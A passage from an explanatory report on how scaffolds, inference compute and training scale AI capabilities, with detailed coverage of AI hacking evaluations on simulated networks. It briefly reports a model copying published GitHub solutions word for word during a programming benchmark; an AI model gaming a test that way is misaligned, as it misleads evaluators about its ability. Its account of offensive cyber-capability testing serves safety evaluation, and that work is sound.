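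Most of the methods improved performance by as much as training the model with more than 5 times the computing would have, and some by as much as more than 20 times. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. But Toolformer was no better at translation, even though it had a translation tool. A small model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second model picked the most promising. Together they beat a model that had taken 26 times as much computing to train.

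The extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the computing for GPT-4's training at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000, not counting labour. But running the improved system could be expensive. The agent scaffold LATS enabled GPT-3.5 to beat GPT-4 on a programming test, a gain of more than 10, but it used about 80 times as much computing per answer.

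These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and people who invent a method tend to test it where it does well. If larger models barely improve on a test, even a modest gain translates into an enormous multiple. Davidson's team calculated a multiple of 1.2 million for one maths test, which they considered implausible.

The measure also works poorly for agents. A model without a scaffold cannot run a program or operate laboratory equipment, so no amount of training compute would match what the scaffold adds. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many scaffolds.

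Scaffolding may also no longer produce some of the gains it did in 2023. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now train models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. A scaffold adds less to a model that already does these things.

### Large and small effects in 2026

Newer experiments compare whole scaffolds on the same tasks with the same models, and their results seem to conflict. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that a single model's score varied by up to 28 points between scaffolds. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, documents and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models through three scaffolds on 139 of the questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and acting. The second had a planner, a worker and a reviewer,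 and the third wrote a complete plan before acting.

On the harder questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% with the planner, worker and reviewer. These figures exclude attempts disrupted by a fault in Anthropic's service. Counting those attempts as failures halves the largest gap between Opus's scaffolds, to 14 points. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points across scaffolds. An elaborate scaffold can also lower scores. On the easier questions, Anthropic's smallest model scored 23% when it planned everything first, half its score with its best scaffold.

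Part of the 28 points may come from tools. The simple loop had an interactive web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Those two scaffolds helped Opus about equally despite their different structures, which is what we would expect if much of the improvement came from the tools.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues collect similar gaps from public leaderboards. On one set of programming tasks, GPT-5 solved 46% with a scaffold designed for programming and 12% with a general-purpose one. They also gave three models 100 programming tasks in a minimal, an improved and a full harness. Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised success rates by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within one harness changed them by at most 5 points.

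Other studies found that the harness hardly mattered. Liu and Han ran seven models through three widely used coding harnesses and, unlike most researchers before them, also repeated runs with nothing changed. Switching the harness changed whether the model passed or failed on 13% of the 45 hard tasks. Rerunning the same setup also changed the outcome on 13%, while switching the model changed it on 26%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found gaps of 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance.

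Dan and colleagues reached a similar result with three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Success rates varied across the scaffolds by less than 2 points for two of the models and by 7.5 points for the third, Inkling. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Nearly all the rest was variation from run to run.

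In these studies, the scaffold affected the cost of solving tasks more than the success rate. In Dan and colleagues' study, one model used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. Vats and Golev found a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. Lower costs alone are enough to support Carlini's argument about crime.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflict comes from the choice of statistic. The scaffold can explain only 0.3% of the variance and still make a noticeable difference to scores. Averaged over Dan and colleagues' three models, the scaffolds solved 92.2%, 94.3% and 95.2% of tasks. The share is tiny because whether a single attempt succeeds depends mostly on the task and luck. If one scaffold succeeded 45% of the time and another 55%, the choice between them would explain only 1% of the variance in single attempts.

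Zhang and colleagues report that harnesses caused almost eight times as much variance as models. But they compared averages over 100 tasks, which removes most of the variation due to luck and all the variation between tasks. They also deliberately chose three models that were close together on a leaderboard, so the models could not differ much.

The gap in points between scaffolds depends heavily on how bad the weakest one is. Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness could not shorten the record of its work, did not retry after a tool failed and did no checking. Liu and Han, by contrast, used finished products that programmers rely on. They also cite a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness solved 19.1% of tasks with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. This shows how much a badly fitted scaffold can lower results, but not that replacing a competent scaffold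 with a good one would add 54 points.

The simplest product in these comparisons, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a loop and a command line. A capable model can use the command line to search files, run tests and save notes, so it can supply several of the missing parts itself. This may be why mini-SWE-agent performs so well compared with larger products.

The effect of a scaffold also depends on the strength of the model. On a widely used set of programming problems, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o's results ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those of Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4 generation ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, the scaffold most affected Inkling, the weakest of the three models.

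Stronger models do not always depend less on their scaffolds. Starace had expected that they would, and Anthropic's models did so on GAIA's easier questions, with gaps of 25, 13 and 3 points from the weakest model to the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the planning scaffolds may have replaced something that Opus normally does itself.

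How much the harness appears to matter also depends on which models are compared. In *ShellBench*, which tested 18 models in all five of its harnesses, the typical spread was 47.9 points between models and 8.3 between harnesses, and no harness brought the weakest models close to the best. Among the five best models, the spread was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses, so for somebody choosing among leading models, the harness matters about as much as the model.

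Benchmarks differ in how much a scaffold can improve scores. Every combination of model and scaffold in Dan and colleagues' experiment solved at least 84% of the tasks, and most solved more than 95%, so a better scaffold could not have added much. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 with its worst scaffold and 32 with its best, a gap of more than 20 percentage points, while the other two models' results still varied little. GAIA left more room for improvement, and its tasks required web pages and documents as well as code.

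A scaffold can do the difficult part of a benchmark task. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test of extracting trade records from an unreliable online source. The scaffold retried failed downloads, fetched every page and removed duplicates, and answers were marked on their form without a check of the records. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left this work to the models and checked the extracted records, scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

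Chance also accounts for some of the published gaps. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a real 13-point difference only about half the time. Tests this small can also produce large gaps by luck, especially when researchers run each combination once.

The effects that persist when tests are repeated are often specific to one combination of model and harness. In Liu and Han's tests, the OpenCode harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not let the model continue answers that had reached a length limit. With another model, it led one rival by 14 points on the hard tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared developers' own harnesses with Inspect, a general-purpose testing framework. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its developer's harness than in Inspect, but GLM scored 6.8 points lower in its developer's harness.

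A leaderboard can correctly identify the best combination of model and scaffold but still misidentify the strongest model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks and rated the reliability of their rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the model scores by at most about 0.1, and removing the remaining doubt would require testing with more scaffolds.

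### What a weak scaffold can hide

A developer's safety test before release applies only to the model in the scaffold used in the test. As Kinniment and colleagues warned about GPT-4, other people may later build a better scaffold, and criminals can do this too.

The choice of setup can change a model's score enough to change a decision about its release. Starace cites 2025 work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming problems under a low-effort setup and 62.2% under a high-effort one. If these had been dangerous tasks, a developer that had decided to withhold any model able to complete half of them would have cleared the model for release based on the low-effort result but withheld it based on the high-effort one.

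Davidson and colleagues concluded in 2023 that testers should use the best scaffolds and other enhancements available, and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model may do later. They added that developers could leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Anthropic's rules at the time counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in just 10% of attempts, and treated the threshold as reached once the model passed half the tasks.

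The 2026 experiments suggest that the margin should vary by test. For a strong model doing ordinary programming in a well-made harness, a different harness will probably add only a few points. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which 35 successive releases of one harness did not significantly improve a fixed model's results but nearly doubled its token use. Starace's results suggest that testers who use a simple loop for less familiar work could underestimate a model by 10 points or much more. Tests of hacking or laboratory planning may have the same problem, unless testers put as much work into their scaffolds as companies put into coding products.

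Testers can reduce the uncertainty by trying a second scaffold, as Starace recommends. If the scores are close, the result is less likely to depend on the scaffold, although two poor scaffolds can also produce similar scores. To measure how long a task agents can complete, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did less tuning for the others. According to Starace, METR regards its published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

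A mistaken test matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot restrict access if a new scaffold makes it dangerous.

Tests can also overstate ability if a scaffold gives the model access to the answers. While preparing *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan and colleagues found that on 351 of the tasks a leading model had solved, it had copied published solutions word for word from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

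## Measurements of scaling: bigger models, longer runs and wider access

A better scaffold leaves the model unchanged. Developers can also train the model with more computing power, and users can let it work longer on each task. The claim that GPT-4's successors could do serious harm depends on how much more capable these changes make the models, and on how soon people outside the leading companies can use models that capable.

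### Three places to spend computing

*Training computation* is the arithmetic that a developer's computers do while fitting a model's parameters to a large amount of text. With more of it, a developer can train a larger model, use more text, or both, and the model learns rarer patterns. According to research by Huang and colleagues, cited in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a small model uses up its capacity on the tasks that dominate its training data, so it cannot learn the rare and complex ones however much data it gets. The paper also compares two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same date. The larger one took nine times as much computation to train and scored higher at every token budget.

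*Post-training* comes after the main training run. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. From late 2024, developers used post-training to produce "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. On some tests of mathematics and science, this helped as much as ten times the training computation would have. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, is a more recent example. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model has the same base as Moonshot's previous model and differs mainly in having had far more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task.

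*Inference computation* is the computing used to run the finished model. It leaves the model unchanged but allows more reasoning, actions and checking. A user can use it for one long attempt or several short ones.

The three kinds of scaling affect one another. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long run well, and developers can train the next model on worked solutions produced in long runs. Developers now also build smaller models and train them on more text than the standard formula for efficient training recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by about 40% a year relative to the size that formula recommends. The number of parameters has therefore become a poor guide to what a model can do.

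### How to read a time horizon

Most benchmarks are too easy for new models or too hard for old ones, which makes it hard to compare models released years apart. A *time horizon* measures a model's ability by the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

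chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For an invented agent with h = 2 hours and b = 1, the chance is 20% on an eight-hour task and 80% on a half-hour task. The same agent therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes.

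The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, publishes horizons for hacking tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. This means the model would succeed within that limit about 80% of the time on tasks like AISI's that take a human expert 16 minutes.

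The 16-minute figure for Sonnet 4.5 refers to how long a task takes human professionals, not how long the model works before it fails. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The figure also doesn't mean that the model could replace an expert for 16 minutes of an ordinary day. METR's professionals know nothing about a task beforehand, so their times resemble those of a new employee, and the tasks are tidier than most real work.

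Tasks of the same length also differ in how likely a model is to complete them. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

### Growth in software and hacking tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4's 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes, a ninetyfold increase in 32 months. METR calculated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

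Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few test tasks were long enough to be difficult for the model. In January, Cotra had guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by March considered this much too conservative.

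In November 2026, METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

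Hacking ability has grown at a similar rate to software ability. AISI's tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for these tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the earlier rate, the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year, and at the revised rate it grows 5.9-fold. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

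AISI lists several weaknesses in these estimates. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more (the longest takes 12), and AISI has timed few people on any of the six. Across the whole set, it timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The trend is also based on few models, although the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of them is left out.

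The tests had also become almost too easy to measure the newest models. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. When a model always solves the tasks, researchers can tell that its horizon is long but can't measure its length.

### Which parts of the trend to trust

Two reanalyses of METR's data suggest that the growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizon of any particular model. One of them, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the time humans take on each task, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons, however, could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts.

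The trend is steadier because such an error affects all models alike. If every task really takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced such an error by assigning stronger people to the harder tasks.

In the other reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as those which take 30. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 came from this easier range. The best models passed it in 2025, and their horizons kept growing.

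A more serious objection is that the tests don't resemble real work closely enough. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with OpenAI and Google data on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

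This objection applies only partly to hacking. Breaking into a system has a clear criterion of success, as the tests do, and the attacker does not have to satisfy a code reviewer. But a real network is unfamiliar and messy, and somebody may be defending it. AISI says its doubling times do not show how well models would do against defended systems.

### What a larger token budget adds

AISI set its limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable between models. The limit also makes models look less able than they are, and AISI measured the size of this effect in several studies in 2026.

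AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which the institute and a company called Irregular each ran models from before and during November 2025 on part of their private collections of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds of action and result. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens towards 50 million. Longer runs helped older models too, but they helped newer ones more.

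The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. Going from 2 to 4 million takes 2 million more tokens, while going from 25 to 50 million takes 25 million more for the same improvement.

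Even so, the long runs were cheap. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never as much as $60. The cost per success is more useful to an attacker, and it is about $33 if each attempt costs $10 and three in ten succeed. As the token budget rises, the cost per success falls at first because attempts that would have stopped early now finish. It later rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that can no longer succeed.

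The token budget also changes the estimated horizon. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' 80% horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

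Newer models gain more from long runs, so progress looks faster when models are tested with a larger token budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, a difference that would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months. AISI's figure of 4.7 months, measured with the smaller budget, may therefore understate how fast hacking ability has grown for someone willing to pay for long runs.

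### Why it matters that an agent can check its work

Extra tokens help with some tasks more than others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task under each of two conditions. The agents could submit an effectively unlimited number of answers (up to 999). In one condition they learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other only that it had been saved. The team also used AISI's earlier hacking results, bringing the total to 12 models.

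The main results compare the budget that published tests usually allow with a larger one:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics, with code | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
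| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing programs | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small because published tests already allow large budgets, so the usual scores include most of the benefit of long runs. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, the usual budget is tiny, but multiplying it by more than 600 still barely improved performance.

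According to AISI, long runs help most where an agent can check its own work. For example, an agent can run a program it has written or see whether an attempted break-in worked. It can then use a failure to decide what to change, and stop once it succeeds. An agent that gives medical advice has no patient to observe, so it cannot tell which answers are better.

The experiment with feedback supports this. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the agents had no tools, answering repeatedly raised their scores by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was correct and by 9.3 points when they did not. On TerminalBench, this feedback made no significant difference, perhaps because an agent at a command line can already test its work.

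McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct. Without feedback, a user would have to work out which answer was correct. When the team counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Longer runs should therefore increase the danger of misuse more in hacking than in fields with slow or unclear feedback. All ten models that AISI tested on its short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. But it may take days to find out whether a laboratory experiment worked, and a larger token budget does not shorten the wait.

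### Trading training for running time

If running a model for longer can replace training, somebody with a modest model could match a much larger one by paying for the extra computation. Ruiloba Portilla examined this possibility during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. The team has proposed halting the development of superintelligence through an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The ban would achieve less if developers could compensate for smaller training runs by using more computation at inference.

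Ruiloba Portilla finds that more inference can only partly make up for less training compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more, to reach the same score. The supporting example uses GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Those figures imply a lower ratio of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both ratios fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of 10 to 100.

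The exchange also stops working at some point. In every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, although newer models generally levelled off at higher token counts. Smaller models fell furthest behind on hard tasks. On a test of scientific programming, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one.

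Most of this analysis compares models from different developers, so some of the apparent effect of training computation may come from better data or post-training. The two OpenAI models are a cleaner comparison, but they are only one pair.

The continued rise in AISI's hacking scores is largely compatible with these plateaus. A success rate that rises by the same amount with each doubling already shows diminishing returns, since each improvement takes twice as many resources as the one before. Ruiloba Portilla also relied mostly on examination-style questions, which give an agent less opportunity to test its answers than hacking does.

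### Falling costs and open weights

An ability is less dangerous when only a few companies can afford or obtain it than when anyone can. Access widens as the price of a given level of performance falls and as developers release open-weight models that match older closed ones.

Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, falls by a median of 73-fold a year. A weighted estimate that leaves out one extreme case gives 27-fold. If the same rates applied to hacking, a $10 attempt would cost between 14 and 37 cents a year later. As prices fall, an attacker with little money could also afford the long runs with large token budgets that only well-funded testers pay for today.

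Several measurements from late 2026 put open-weight models between three and seven months behind the best closed ones:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons and found a lag of about 4.4 months. At any moment, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long.
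- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of hacking ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on it was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The lag in hacking is the longest of these, at six to seven months. If the horizon for hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of six and a half months means the best closed models can do hacking tasks about 2.6 times as long as those the best open models can do.

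A lag of half a year gives defenders some time to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model without restrictions. It does little to help the organisations that Murphy and Stone describe, which are slow to install updates.

Not everyone who can download a model can run it. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, these parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A criminal group would have to rent or buy specialised hardware, or use a company that runs the model for customers and might notice the misuse.

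### Removing an ability before release

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers before publishing the weights in November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

The reduction was small compared with the gain since the previous model, which had scored 33%. One likely reason is that much of hacking is ordinary programming skill. A model that has learned to find and fix faults in unfamiliar code has also learned much of what it needs to exploit them, and Moonshot could hardly remove that skill without making the model less useful.

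One advantage of removing material from training, rather than teaching a model to refuse, is that a user has to add the missing ability instead of just getting round a refusal. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model further, including on attack material. Repeated attempts would also recover some of the lost performance without any training, as long as the model does not fail on the same tasks every time.

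## Hacking tests on simulated networks

AISI's time horizons for hacking come from small, self-contained tasks, whereas an attack on a company usually takes many steps on many machines. Testers therefore use two main formats. In a *capture-the-flag* puzzle, the model has to exploit a security weakness to read a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network on which the model has to link many steps into one attack. Testers can count how many steps the model completes, so they learn something even from a failed run.

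### GPT-4 and published flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test on real software that used neither format. A GPT-4 agent tried to exploit 15 *one-day* vulnerabilities, which are flaws that have been published but that some users may not have fixed yet. (A *zero-day* is a flaw that an attacker exploits before the vendor knows of it or has fixed it.) The group had earlier shown that such agents could hack toy websites.

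The 15 flaws affected websites, software packages and a tool for running programs in isolation. Eight had a severity rating of high or critical in a public catalogue of flaws. One was of a kind that attackers had used to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. Fang and colleagues installed the vulnerable software on isolated machines and gave the agent a command line, a web browser, web search and the published description of each flaw. The scaffold was 91 lines of code.

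GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87%. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none. The 87% figure counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked, while a single attempt worked 40% of the time. An attacker who can retry unnoticed would have a success rate near 87%, but one whose first failure alerts the victim would have a rate closer to 40%.

An attempt cost $3.52 on average, so each success cost $8.80, counting failed attempts. Fang and colleagues estimated that a security professional would charge $25 per flaw, based on rough guesses of half an hour's work and a rate of $50 an hour.

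Without the descriptions, the success rate fell from 87% to 7%, or one flaw out of 15. GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them, so the descriptions seem to have helped with exploiting flaws as well as finding them. This suggests that the GPT-4 agent mainly threatened organisations that were slow to fix known flaws.

The study has several weaknesses. The agent could search the web, where other people may have posted working attacks, and the main experiment did not separate working out an attack from looking one up. GPT-4 could not have memorised most of the flaws, though, because 11 of the 15 became public after its training data ended. The comparison with two free scanners, which scored zero, was weak because scanners search for flaws but cannot exploit them on their own, and several of the 15 were of a type they could not examine. The sample was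 small and included only open-source software whose flaws the team could reproduce. The team also left its instructions to the agent out of the paper for fear of misuse, which made the result harder to check.

### From puzzles to networks

Flag puzzles became much less useful as models improved. AISI grades its puzzles from beginner to expert level. No model could solve any of the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the American research organisation RAND, suggests that such puzzles may soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

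Even a difficult puzzle tests one skill at a time. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that the institute began building its own ranges because puzzles were unrealistic, not complex enough, and poor at representing the monitoring that an attacker has to avoid. A range can also include different operating systems and a realistic layout of machines.

A linked attack also lets an attacker build on someone else's earlier progress, which a single puzzle does not. RAND observed a model using progress another model had already made against the same target, which saved time and money. A company that only partly cleans up after one intrusion may therefore make the next one cheaper.

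### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. AISI estimated in one publication that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones and in another that it would take 20, so the human comparison is approximate.

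AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run by any model completed 22 steps. Those steps would take an expert about 6 of the estimated 14 hours needed for all 32, so more than half the work was in the last ten. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged fewer than 1.5 of the 7 steps.

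In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Both models could use up to 100 million tokens.

If all 32 steps were equally difficult and a single failure ended the run, a model would have to get each step right about 96% of the time to succeed in 30% of runs, because 0.963^32 is about 0.3. Such a model would complete 18 steps per run on average. Mythos Preview's higher average suggests that its failures were concentrated in the later, longer stages of the attack.

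Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about how well it could attack industrial equipment. AISI then tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model and reported that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

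With only ten runs each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. The first solution of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement. It also shows that a safety test can go out of date before a developer releases a model under a new name.

Both networks were small and had no defenders or defensive software. The attacker started with access to the network and was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

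### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

Fang and colleagues had found a similar division between finding flaws and exploiting them in GPT-4, which did far better when told where the flaw was. A model that is good only at exploitation is most dangerous to organisations that install updates late, because an attacker can take the flaws from public announcements. If the model can also find new flaws, it threatens even organisations that install every update on the day it appears.

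It is also harder to show that a model helps find flaws in practice. Fuzzers and human researchers already find many, so a long list of the model's discoveries does not show how many would have gone unfound without it.

Later tests by the security company Irregular point to improvement in finding flaws as well. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its FrontierCyber tests require models to discover zero-days in real software and hardware. The table compares two OpenAI models from 2026:

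| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are an imperfect guide to what is hard for a model. It failed every elite challenge, which suggests that it could find some new flaws but was still far from finding the most difficult ones. On another of Irregular's tests, which requires a model to plan and carry out a complete attack and recover from mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

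### Zero Energy

After models had completed both of its first ranges, AISI built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, helped review the design.

The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate sections for corporate systems, management and research. The network's protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that automatically protects individual machines. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section, starting with no login details and no instructions on how to proceed.

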